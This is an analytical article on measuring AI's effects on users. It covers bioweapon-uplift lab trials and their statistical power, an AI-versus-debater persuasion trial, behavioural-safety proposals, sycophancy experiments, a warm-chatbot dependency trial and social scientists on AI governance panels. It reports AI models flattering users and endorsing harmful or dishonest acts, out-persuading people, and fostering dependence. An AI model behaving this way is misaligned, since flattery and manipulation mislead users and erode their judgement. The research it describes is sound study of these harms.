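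Some other results favoured the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The people with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Across the tasks, they were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that a model makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

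Records of what participants did help explain why the benefit was small. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong DNA sequences, which a beginner is unlikely to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from a description. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that they were at a disadvantage.

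Tests done on a computer can give very different results. In one trial from the same list of earlier trials, 57 novices worked on biology problems entirely on screen and were about four times as accurate with a model as without one. The two trials differed in tasks and participants, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the difference in results is what one would expect if answering questions about laboratory work and doing it are separate constructs.

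Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case. The models are now more than a year old, and a determined attacker might practise for longer than eight weeks. In one respect the trial was easier than a real attack, because they supplied the laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to obtain. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, provided some of the funding. It had a seat on the advisory board and advised on the design but did not control it.

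### How many people a trial needs

Hong and colleagues planned for much higher success rates than they found. They assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without a model and 40.4% with one, and experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect differences that large. The researchers calculate that, with so few people succeeding, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

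How large would it have had to be? The following estimate is the author's own calculation, not a published figure. Suppose 6% of beginners succeed without a model and researchers want to detect a rise to 12%. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, 0.06 and 0.12. The value of *z*₁ depends on how much risk of a false alarm the researchers accept, and *z*₂ on how much risk of missing a real effect. The usual choices are 5% and 20%, which give 1.96 and 0.84. So *n* is 7.85 × 0.162 ÷ 0.0036, or roughly 350 people in each group. The total of about 700 is more than four times the size of the Boston trial, and at 156 hours per person the study would take over 100,000 hours of laboratory time.

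Large effects are much easier to detect. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning for the smallest increase that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold one. By the same formula, a trial needs only about 60 people per group for a 95% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 30%. The Boston trial was big enough, and its main result makes a fivefold increase very unlikely. The result can't rule out a doubling, which would worry many people if the skill were making a virus.

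Researchers disagree about which mistake to guard against. Vaccaro and colleagues think missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm, so they ask for a 95% chance of detecting an effect and would keep the usual 5% limit on false alarms. When a trial finds no significant difference, they want researchers to show that any effect falls within a preset range before anyone calls the model safe. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines presented at a workshop, recommends a 0.5% limit on false alarms for new causal claims. It points out that only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences hold up when researchers test them with new data.

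With a fixed number of participants, a stricter limit on false alarms means more missed dangers. Meeting both demands in the 6% to 12% example would take about 890 people per group, again by the author's calculation. For a decision about releasing a model, Vaccaro and colleagues seem closer to being right, because a company can repeat a trial after a false alarm but can't recall a model that people have already copied. The stricter limit makes more sense for a claim that other scientists will build on.

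*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues, after a trial of a protocol with volunteers, that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies. It recommends that researchers instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do, because nobody currently uses these studies to get a simple yes-or-no answer.

The Boston trial partly supports this, since the observations about YouTube and faulty DNA sequences are at least as informative as the main result. But companies have promised to act when a model gives significant help to someone building a weapon. To decide whether a model has reached that point, they need to know how often its help would turn failure into success, which a detailed description of a handful of volunteers can't show.

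### A trial of persuasion

Studying persuasion takes far fewer resources than laboratory work, because a conversation takes minutes and every participant produces a usable result. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first experiment, each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about UK policy. They then had a text conversation with a person or an AI system that was trying to persuade them, and rated the statement again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic. The AI persuaders had instructions to rely on information, which earlier research had found to be the most effective strategy.

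The human persuaders included 132 ordinary online workers, 87 of the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had good opportunity and incentive to do well because they chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool showed them how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view and what the AI would have said in their place.

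| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

No individual persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Coaching made the debaters write more and use more facts, but it didn't significantly improve their results.

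The second experiment also tested a possible reason for the AI's lead. Debaters had written about 54 words per message and spent about a minute and a half on each, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, though a real campaign would have no reason to slow its AI down. The AI seems to win largely by supplying more information, but the researchers changed length and speed together, so they can't say which matters more.

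Agreement on a scale is a questionable measure of persuasion, because people may move the slider out of politeness or change their minds again the next day. The fourth experiment partly addressed this by asking for real money, since donating is an action and therefore better evidence of influence than a rating. Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm at raising donations to Save the Children.

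All the conversations were in text, which disadvantages people who are used to arguing aloud. The study also compares AI with people rather than testing people who use AI, so it isn't strictly an uplift study. A campaigner who edits an AI's messages might do better than either alone, or might only slow the AI down.

### What goes wrong in practice

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running one in the summer of 2025. Two co-authors also worked on the Boston trial. The interviewees described 16 studies with a median of 110 participants, and only half of the studies had a social scientist on the team.

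Paskov and colleagues sorted the difficulties into nine kinds, four of which they regard as familiar from other fields. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, for example, and one team studied law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Tasks have to be narrow enough to study, so finding no benefit on one route to a weapon doesn't rule out a benefit on others. Reports often leave out basic facts, such as whether participants had a day or a week to complete the task. Readers take a result about one model at one time as an answer to much broader questions.

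Four more problems have precedents, but the usual remedies don't work well enough. One is keeping the control group from using AI. Control patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug, whereas almost anyone can open a chatbot. In Boston, the researchers blocked AI tools on the laptops and the network, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still admitted using AI to study.

Participants also know whether they have a chatbot, so part of any effect may come from what they expect of it. Their skill with AI varies and keeps improving. And it's hard to define "without AI" when ordinary software increasingly has AI built in.

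Paskov and colleagues saw only one problem as truly new, which is that an AI model can change while it is being tested. One interviewee had designed a study around a model that could run code, then found that it had begun refusing requests. Two new models came out during the eight weeks of the Boston study, and the researchers added both. Everyone in the group using AI got them at the same time, so the comparison with the other group is still fair. But the result reflects a changing set of models, so it can't show what any one of them would do.

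Sixteen interviews are enough to identify problems but not to show how common they are, and only one interviewee worked at an AI company. Still, the list of problems supports the calls for social scientists more specifically than a general appeal to expertise would. Paskov and colleagues say AI researchers have made far too little use of fields with long experience of trials, such as medicine, psychology and economics. Experienced trialists could help immediately with the four familiar problems and probably with the next four. They have no ready solution for a model that changes during a trial, and would need developers to keep a fixed version available.

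### Trials that take longer than model releases

The Boston trial ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. Developers would get the results of such a trial too late unless they delayed every release, which would put them behind their competitors. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that repeating a full study for every version would halt evaluation. A researcher interviewed by Bo and colleagues also doubted that tests with people could keep up with frequent updates.

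Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, based on how uplift has varied with those scores in models already tested with people. Researchers would then run human trials only as spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeds a danger threshold.

This method could work even if benchmarks exaggerate how much models help people, as long as they exaggerate consistently. The health-chatbot trial is discouraging because exam scores poorly predicted how well people did. The method also needs many comparable trials, but so far there are only a few, and they use different tasks and scoring methods.

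An interviewee in Paskov and colleagues' study noted that many companies release a new system to some customers before others, and suggested comparing people who have it with people still waiting. This costs little and involves real users. It would suit studies of emotional dependence or productivity, where harm builds up slowly and a company can still change course, but not studies of whether a system helps people make weapons, because the first group of users might include someone who intends to make one.

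Researchers can also save time by piloting a study with AI agents, which might expose a badly designed task before any volunteer sees it. But the agents are a poor replacement for volunteers, just as simulated patients were a poor replacement for real ones in the health-chatbot trial.

Experimenters can also choose questions whose answers will last. The exact size of the AI's lead over debaters will change with the next model, but the finding that the lead depends on the amount of information should be useful for longer, as should the finding that beginners can't tell when a model has given them a faulty DNA sequence. But people change too, and one interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that the same participants would perform differently six months later because they would be more used to AI.

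Paskov and colleagues advise governments to rely on several studies of different kinds, together with forecasts and scenarios, until faster methods exist. But forecasts can be far off, as in the Boston trial, where experts overestimated how many people would succeed by a factor of nearly two for those without a model and about five for those with one.

Results also go out of date at different rates. A finding that last year's models gave little help is weak evidence about this year's more capable models. But if last year's models could out-argue world champions, that remains a concern, because newer models are unlikely to be less persuasive unless developers deliberately made them so.

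## Effects on users' behaviour as a safety matter

In their open letter, Sacher and colleagues worry more about influence that nobody intends than about models instructed to persuade, such as the one that out-argued champion debaters. A company may build a chatbot only to answer questions about diabetes, but how it answers can still affect whether someone books an appointment, feels able to manage the illness or uses the chatbot again. They argue that these effects are a safety matter and that developers should routinely test for them.

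### The argument in the open letter

Sacher and colleagues start from the idea that an AI system that interacts with people often works as a behavioural intervention, whether or not anyone planned it. A behavioural intervention is usually something like a course for people who want to stop smoking. Like such a course, a chatbot gives advice, encouragement and feedback, but it can reach far more people.

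They then argue that such a system can do harm without making a mistake. Someone who gets accurate advice in a confident tone every day may stop checking it or trusting their own judgement. Repeated reassurance may lead a person to put off getting help, even if it is reasonable each time. As evidence, they cite research on automation bias (the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice) and a review of mental-health chatbots that raised concerns about delays in seeing a professional. They expect more risk when people treat the system as a social being or when it adapts to their habits.

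Their other two premises are that these harms are often predictable and that developers rarely check for them. Developers tend to measure accuracy, efficiency and user satisfaction, and a person who is growing dependent on a chatbot might well be satisfied. The case for hiring behavioural scientists depends mostly on these premises. They would have little to contribute at the design stage if nobody could foresee the harms, and developers would have less need to hire them if the harms were already being measured.

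The letter contains no new data, and at least six of its 19 references are to its authors' own work. It cites none of the trials of flattering and companionable chatbots described below, so those trials are a fairly independent test of its premises.

### Defining and measuring behavioural safety

Sacher and colleagues define behavioural safety as the extent to which an AI system identifies, reduces and monitors predictable risks to users' decisions, motivation, emotional wellbeing, sense of agency and help-seeking over time. Taken literally, this measures how well a system manages risk rather than what happens to its users. A chatbot with elaborate monitoring could score well even if its users got worse, while a lack of monitoring could give a harmless chatbot a bad score. The five outcomes can also conflict. A soothing reply may improve someone's mood but make them less likely to see a doctor,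 and the definition includes no way to weigh these effects against each other.

One of the tools they recommend is COM-B, a model in which behaviour depends on capability, opportunity and motivation. If the users of a health chatbot stop going to their doctor, they may have lost the confidence to describe symptoms to a person (capability), the local clinic may have cut its hours (opportunity), or the chatbot may have reassured them so much that they feel no need to go (motivation). Rewording the chatbot's replies might help with motivation but would not change the clinic's hours. A related taxonomy lists 93 techniques for changing behaviour, which researchers could use to label what a chatbot does in a conversation.

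Ecological momentary assessment means asking people short questions repeatedly during their daily lives, usually on their phones. The diary in the earlier example of emotional dependence is one form of it. People report what they feel at the time, so their answers depend less on memory.

In a micro-randomised trial, researchers randomise the same person many times. Imagine that a chatbot for anxious people decides at random each evening whether to end the conversation by suggesting that the user ring a friend. With 100 users and 30 evenings, the researchers get 3,000 random assignments. In the simplest case, they estimate the effect as:

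effect = average of *Y* when *A* = 1, minus average of *Y* when *A* = 0

Here *A* is 1 on evenings with the suggestion and 0 on the others, and *Y* records whether the user phoned anyone before the next morning. The 3,000 evenings provide less information than single evenings from 3,000 different people would, because one person's evenings resemble each other, but the design still gets a lot of information from a small group.

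Micro-randomised trials work well for effects that show up within hours, but they are poorly suited to the slow effects that Sacher and colleagues fear most. Every participant gets both versions of the chatbot, so researchers cannot tell which one caused a gradual loss of confidence. To study that, they have to keep each participant on one assigned version for weeks.

### Whom the recommendations address

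| Addressed to | What Sacher and colleagues ask for |
|---|---|
| Developers and deployers | Treat behavioural effects as a core part of evaluation, with scenario tests before release and long-term studies of systems that people use repeatedly |
| Research teams and organisations | Involve behavioural scientists from the design stage onwards, including in writing prompts, fine-tuning models and planning evaluations |
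| Funders | Set aside money for behavioural tests, simulation studies and monitoring after release |
| The research community | Build shared benchmarks, with standard scenarios and validated measures of trust, reliance, decision quality and emotional impact |
| Institutions and funders | Support joint training, mixed teams and common evaluation standards |

The amount of testing should depend on how risky the system is, how heavily people use it and how sensitive the subject is. Sacher and colleagues also accept simulated users for exploratory fault-finding, alongside research with real people where a system meaningfully affects them. That limit is sensible because simulated patients predicted real ones badly in the health-chatbot trial.

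The letter's fourth recommendation is the hardest to carry out. It calls for evaluators to look beyond task success to "psychological competence", its term for how a system's replies affect users' thinking, emotions and decisions through framing, tone, feedback and apparent authority. The letter describes this as a provisional concept and "not as a validated construct". A benchmark for it would start with the weakness that Bean and colleagues found in many existing benchmarks, unless somebody first did the slower work of defining and validating the concept.

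### The authors and the revised version

The nine authors have posts in medicine, brain sciences, economics, statistics and social science at universities including Imperial College London, University College London, Duke and Harvard. Their listed affiliations also include the Behavioral AI Institute in Paris, a non-profit whose work includes "behavioral safety evaluation", according to its webinar announcement, *Behavioral AI Horizon*. The institute wants people who understand human behaviour to have "a seat at the table" as AI develops.

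Several authors help run the institute or are close to it. Starling Insights identified Antoine Ferrère as the institute's president, and Bescy's *Exploring the Intersection of BeSci & AI*, a notice for a panel discussion, lists Samuel Salzer as co-founder and director. Ganna Pogrebna was the main speaker at the webinar.

Some of them also have businesses in the area. Sacher AI appears to be the lead author's own company, since its job advertisement, *Behavioural Science & Design Lead*, describes its chief executive as a co-founder of the institute. The company sells PromptSafe, which tests chatbots by having simulated users talk to them, one of the methods the letter recommends. Ferrère founded LumenX, which, according to Le Village by CA's *LumenX AI*, uses AI-moderated conversations to predict people's perceptions and decisions for companies. These authors could earn money if developers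 and funders followed the advice, though this doesn't make the premises false.

*Wellcome Open Research*, the journal that published the letter, normally makes its referees' reports public, but searches found none for this letter, so it isn't clear what the reviewers asked for. The first version, as quoted by Starling Insights in March, called for treating "behavioural considerations" as core infrastructure. The June version describes "behavioural science" as the "foundational infrastructure" and changes "behavioural expertise" to "behavioural science expertise".

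The revised wording makes a larger claim because treating behavioural science as infrastructure gives a role to particular disciplines, whereas any team can take behavioural considerations seriously. The paper responds to the objection that fields such as human-computer interaction already do this work by saying that behavioural science complements them.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

Sycophancy in a chatbot is excessive agreement with the user, or flattery. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) points out that a chatbot is likely to say yes whether a user asks if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. Training on people's ratings is one cause of sycophancy.

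The best-known experiments are in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users said they had done, and found that the models did so 49% more often than people. A 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues gives the details. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had decided against the poster, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* mentions someone who had left rubbish in a park with no bins.

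Another test used 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The researchers counted only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved, which the typical model gave to about 1,430 of the statements. The models endorsed the action in 47% of those replies, so the typical model explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of the full set. Cheng and colleagues say their findings hold when they also count implicit approval.

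The researchers then tested how sycophancy affects people. In one experiment, 804 participants read about a conflict, imagined being the person in the wrong, and were randomly assigned to read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the human consensus. In another, 800 participants recalled a real dispute of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The published paper includes a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 participants.

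| Difference between the sycophantic and the other chatbot, on a seven-point scale | Imagined conflict | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effects are smaller for real conflicts, which are the better guide to ordinary use. After one short conversation, what people said they intended to do changed by half a point on a seven-point scale, which is modest, and nobody checked whether they later apologised.

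It is also not certain which chatbot caused the difference. Flattery may have made people stubborn, or the other chatbot, which Scientific American says was instructed to be critical, may have made them sorry. This hardly matters to a developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot, but it does matter for the claim that sycophantic AI makes people worse than they would be without a chatbot.

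Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% higher for quality, trusted that chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. This directly supports the letter's point about satisfaction scores, because a developer who measured only how much users liked the advice would have chosen the version that left them less willing to make amends. The researchers also found that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider their point of view, which is a likely reason for the effect.

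Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in politics. For *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, they ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four language models and four political topics. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first stated their position on an issue such as gun control and how certain they were, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to different conditions.

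Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme, increased their overconfidence, and strengthened their belief that they were better than average, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. The paper had not been peer reviewed when PsyPost reported on it.

Rathje and colleagues warn of AI "echo chambers", which form through repeated use, but they, like Cheng and colleagues, measured people after a single reading or conversation. Sacher and colleagues are concerned with effects that accumulate, and these experiments can't show whether, over time, people get used to flattery, grow tired of it or come to need it.

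### A month with a friendlier chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues studied repeated chatbot use. Most of the team worked at the University of Oxford or AISI. They wanted to vary how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with the user, through behaviour such as humour, claims to have feelings and signs of personal interest.

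The researchers adjusted how strongly the model sought a relationship with users by altering its internal workings. Instructions would have been a cruder method, since users can talk a chatbot out of them. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers replaced such a list, *h*, with *h* + λ*v*, where *v* is the direction that corresponds to seeking a relationship. A positive λ makes the model warmer, a negative one makes it colder, and zero leaves it unchanged. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, with λ ranging from −1 to +1, to study how the effects varied with λ.

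In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults had a five-to-ten-minute conversation every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five versions, to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot that did or didn't remember earlier conversations. A second group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later. The first nine rows of the table are differences on scales of 0 to 100, and the last two are in standard deviations (SD).

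| Measure | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
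| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 SD (not significant) |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

The results on health are the most important for the letter, and they support it only in part. People became more attached to the warm versions without finding them more useful, an effect of the kind that accuracy tests would miss. But a month of attachment didn't measurably harm them. The margin of error for emotional health was only 0.05 standard deviations in either direction, so the trial was large enough to rule out all but a very small average effect. The result also doesn't support companies' claims that AI companionship is good for people.

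The appeal of the warm versions also faded. They were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only four points more by the twentieth, because people tired of the warm chatbots and came to like the cold ones more. Meanwhile, participants in every group grew sadder about conversations ending, and this happened faster with the warm versions. Much of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the distinction addiction researchers draw between liking and wanting, since a person with an addiction may want something more while enjoying it less.

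Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking and their wanting rose or fell over the month. For 23% of people, wanting rose while liking fell, which they treat as a sign of dependency. The warm versions made this pattern more common, with one extra case for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one (the "number needed to harm"), a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. With emotional topics as well as a warm chatbot, there was one extra case for every 11 people, a difference of about nine percentage points.

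The four patterns cover everyone in the analysis, so the worrying group can include people whose feelings barely changed. The result therefore doesn't show that almost a quarter of users are dependent. The figure of 23 also comes from a one-sided test with a *p*-value of 0.025, which is right at the usual limit for a two-sided test. Collins (2025), in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, complains that the field resembles experimental psychology when small samples and barely significant results were common. The trials by Cheng's and Kirk's teams are large and preregistered, which answers part of this complaint, but the dependency figure needs a second trial before anyone bases policy on it.

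People who discussed politics for a month ended up in slightly better emotional health than people who had a single conversation, by 0.09 SD. The size of this benefit is doubtful, because the researchers hadn't assigned people randomly between the two trials and the estimate is unusually close to the bottom of the margin of error printed in the paper (0.08 to 0.25). Emotional conversations showed no such benefit. Within the main trial, people assigned to emotional topics did slightly worse than those assigned to politics, by 0.06 SD. Kirk and colleagues interpret this more as a missed opportunity than as direct harm.

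These results are averages for a general population using a model far smaller than the leading ones. A trial of this size could easily miss a rare but severe harm, such as a crisis in someone who was already ill. Four weeks may also be too short for a person to start neglecting friends.

### Whether experts could have predicted this

The experiments support the claim that chatbots change what people think and intend even when nobody designed them to. They give less support to the claim that the harms are predictable. Kirk and colleagues correctly expected emotional conversations to deepen attachment. They also thought withholding a user's chat history might reduce attachment, but memory made little difference, even though participants clearly noticed it. Sacher and colleagues likewise list personalisation among the causes of dependence. They may still be right about systems that infer and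 exploit a user's weaknesses, because memory is only one kind of personalisation.

Attachment peaked with the moderately warm version (λ = 0.5), and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 had a λ of about 0.28, so making it somewhat warmer might increase attachment and making it much warmer might reduce it. That estimate relies on another AI model's ratings of warmth. Still, a designer working from general principles could easily have predicted the wrong direction of effect.

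A fairer test would be to ask both behavioural scientists and engineers to forecast the results of such trials, as experts did for the Boston biology trial. If the behavioural scientists did clearly better, the letter's case for involving them at the design stage would be much stronger.

AI developers and researchers are increasingly measuring these effects. According to *AI's Next Safety Test* (D'Rosario, 2025), OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians on how ChatGPT handles subjects such as emotional dependence, and reported up to 80% fewer undesired responses. The company also ran a month-long trial with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The University of Oxford describes SIM-VAIL, a method published in *Nature Medicine* that tests chatbots with simulated users who have conditions such as depression or psychosis.

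But the clinicians' work and SIM-VAIL both assess what a chatbot writes, not how it affects the people who read it. The premise is easier to defend if it is narrowed to say that developers seldom study a system's effects on real users over time before releasing it.

### Cost, thresholds and enforcement

Sacher and colleagues think that early behavioural testing would probably cost less than dealing with harm later, but they give no figures. Kirk's trial gives some idea of the scale. It produced about 37,500 rated conversations of five to ten minutes each, which took participants between 3,100 and 6,300 hours, or at most roughly a quarter of the hours scheduled in the Boston laboratory. A large developer could afford a trial of that size, but for a small company with a weight-loss chatbot, it might cost more than the product. It is also unclear how much testing would be "proportionate" for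 such a company.

The letter also sets no threshold for when a behavioural effect makes a system unsafe. Suppose a developer found that a friendlier voice produced one extra case of the dependency pattern for every 23 users, or over 43,000 cases among a million users. If the pattern is an early stage of something like addiction, the developer should drop the friendlier voice. If it mostly reflects people being a little sad that a study was ending, those cases are little cause for concern. Researchers would have to follow the same people for longer to find out which it is, and somebody would still have to decide how much dependence is acceptable in exchange for a more pleasant product.

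None of the five recommendations is addressed to a legislature or a regulator. Sacher and colleagues ask for clear accountability and openness about behavioural evaluation, but they don't propose giving anyone the power to delay a release or impose a penalty. Yet Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer the sycophantic chatbot, so a company that made its product less flattering could lose customers to one that didn't.

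Kirk's results suggest that this commercial pressure might weaken over time. If the warm chatbots' advantage had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have disappeared after about 11 more sessions. A company that chooses between versions after a single conversation would not see the advantage shrink, and the letter's proposals would not let anyone outside the company require it to wait longer before choosing.

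## Social scientists in the bodies that govern AI

In practice, only a public body could make a company delay releasing a chatbot. Governments have set up several expert bodies on AI since 2023, mostly to advise and test. Some researchers argue that these bodies need social scientists as members and staff, and that reading their papers isn't enough.

Lazar and Nelson made an early version of this argument in 2023 in *AI safety on whose terms?*, objecting that people were already setting research priorities around the prevailing technical agenda. The UK had just put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce, while large AI companies were cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Nelson, a sociologist, had been acting director of the White House science office, as Lazar notes in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*.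 In 2024, Oduro and Kneese's brief for Data & Society proposed a hiring policy for US agencies to address the same complaint.

### How a seat could make a difference

Expert bodies usually start with a vague instruction. The European Union's scientific panel on AI, for example, has to alert officials to "systemic risks". Its members must turn that phrase into a list of harms, and people tend to list the harms they know how to study. A computer security specialist will think of cyberattacks, while a psychologist might add chatbots that leave their users less able to cope alone.

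The members also decide what counts as evidence. Suppose the evidence for the psychologist's worry is 40 interviews with heavy users. Members who are used to benchmark scores may dismiss the interviews as anecdotes and leave the harm out. Funders then have less reason to pay for a proper trial, so next year's members have no better evidence and leave it out again. A social scientist on the panel could explain what interviews can establish and which trial would resolve the question.

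Wording can have a similar effect. In November 2023 the US vice president, Kamala Harris, said that AI safety should cover threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity as a whole. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023), the policy director of Data & Society, observed that many people applauded this, but that the speech still tied policymaking to the idea of "safe AI".

The nearest thing to an account from inside government comes from a UK workshop described in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025). Four of the 13 participants worked on policy in regulatory bodies. The group gave three reasons why AI safety researchers had been so successful with governments: they offered numbers, which policymakers prefer; they recommended specific measures, such as compulsory red-teaming; and those measures fitted into existing rules. Many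 regulatory bodies involve few social scientists apart from economists, which makes it harder to present other kinds of evidence in a form that officials can act on.

This fits the argument for membership, but it is weak evidence. Pi and colleagues support the point about staffing by citing two earlier publications, one of them on pandemic policy, rather than by counting regulators' staff. They also say that most participants worked on AI safety or critical theory and few built AI tools, which may be why the participants seldom disagreed.

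### Proposals that stop short of membership

Pi and colleagues want behavioural researchers to agree on measurable indicators, coordinate across disciplines and keep in regular contact with policymakers, but they don't ask for seats on governing bodies. They also propose "living" evidence reviews, which researchers would update as new studies appear. A regulator could then judge companies by results, as the UK's Financial Conduct Authority does under its Consumer Duty. The seller of a companion chatbot could design it freely but would have to monitor whether users' independence or wellbeing was declining.

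They also warn against treating AI's problems as ones only experts can solve, and want the public to help make the rules. This complicates the case for adding social scientists to governing bodies, because social scientists are experts too.

In AIhub's *Governing the rise of interactive AI will require behavioral insights* (2026), Pi made the bolder claim that behavioural science should be a "foundational element" of AI governance. Like Sacher and colleagues, she is mainly concerned with harm that builds up slowly. As a precedent, she cites the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which used behavioural experiments to test how default settings influence people's choices. The experiments concerned Apple and Google's dominance, not chatbots, but they show a regulator using this sort of evidence in its own investigation.

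The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, also recommends using behavioural science but doesn't call for behavioural scientists to sit on the bodies that govern AI. The OECD's web page on AI in government, *Behavioural science*, gives an example from Canada. The Ontario Securities Commission found that people were most likely to follow investment advice from a human adviser using AI, and had no clear preference between advice from a human alone and advice from AI alone.

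In the United Arab Emirates, a government behavioural science group and a technology institute tested a language model's simulation of citizens. The simulation correctly identified the most effective messages but often overestimated their effects. A ministry with nobody trained to check the results might have planned a campaign around the inflated figures. This is an argument for employing behavioural scientists, though a good statistician would probably have noticed the error too.

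### Better rules for weighing evidence

Another solution is to improve the governing bodies' procedures without changing their membership. Fields differ in what they accept as evidence. Health officials generally rely on randomised trials and observational data, while economic policymakers also use theory and forecasts. Health policy has GRADE, a formal system for rating how far to trust a finding, but AI policy has no established equivalent.

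Reformers want AI policy to develop such methods and ways to combine conflicting studies. They would also require companies to disclose more about their safety tests and would give outside researchers legal protection. They also suggest agreeing in advance how to respond to particular findings. For example, a panel might decide that if two month-long trials find that a design feature makes users dependent, developers must remove it or justify keeping it. Engineers could apply that rule even if the panel lost its only psychologist.

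Someone has to write the rules on what evidence a panel accepts, and a rule that admits only randomised trials excludes most ethnography before anyone has read it. Until such rules exist, panels rely on their members' judgement. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, in 2025, was not limited to peer-reviewed work. Its writers judged for themselves which sources were good enough, so it mattered a good deal who they were.

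The two approaches are compatible, and Nelson has since supported better procedures too. Procedures will probably do more in the long run because they bind every member of a panel. Social scientists may be most useful on a panel when it is writing its procedures.

### Who sits on the panels

The author compiled the count below from official lists and public profiles. It includes anyone whose background, post or main research is in psychology, behavioural science, economics, sociology, anthropology or political science. It leaves out philosophers, lawyers, journalists and computer scientists who study how people use technology.

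| Body | Members | Social scientists | What the official list gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 | 2 | Short biographies |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, writing team | 33 and the chair | At least 1 | Names and employers |
| EU scientific panel under the AI Act | 60 | At least 1 | Names and nationalities |

Only the UN figure is close to a full count, and even there the biographies list people's positions more often than their training. The other two figures are minimums, so the table can't show which body has the smallest share.

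The two social scientists on the UN panel are Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, a social psychologist who studies children's rights online, and Leslie Teo, a former chief economist of Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Most of the other members are computer scientists or engineers, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. Including the four computer scientists whose biographies mention human-AI interaction, human-computer interaction or AI's effects on society (Juho Kim, Alvitta Ottley, Hoda Heidari and Aleksandra Korolova) would raise the total to six. Four members, twice the number of social scientists, work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta or Salesforce.

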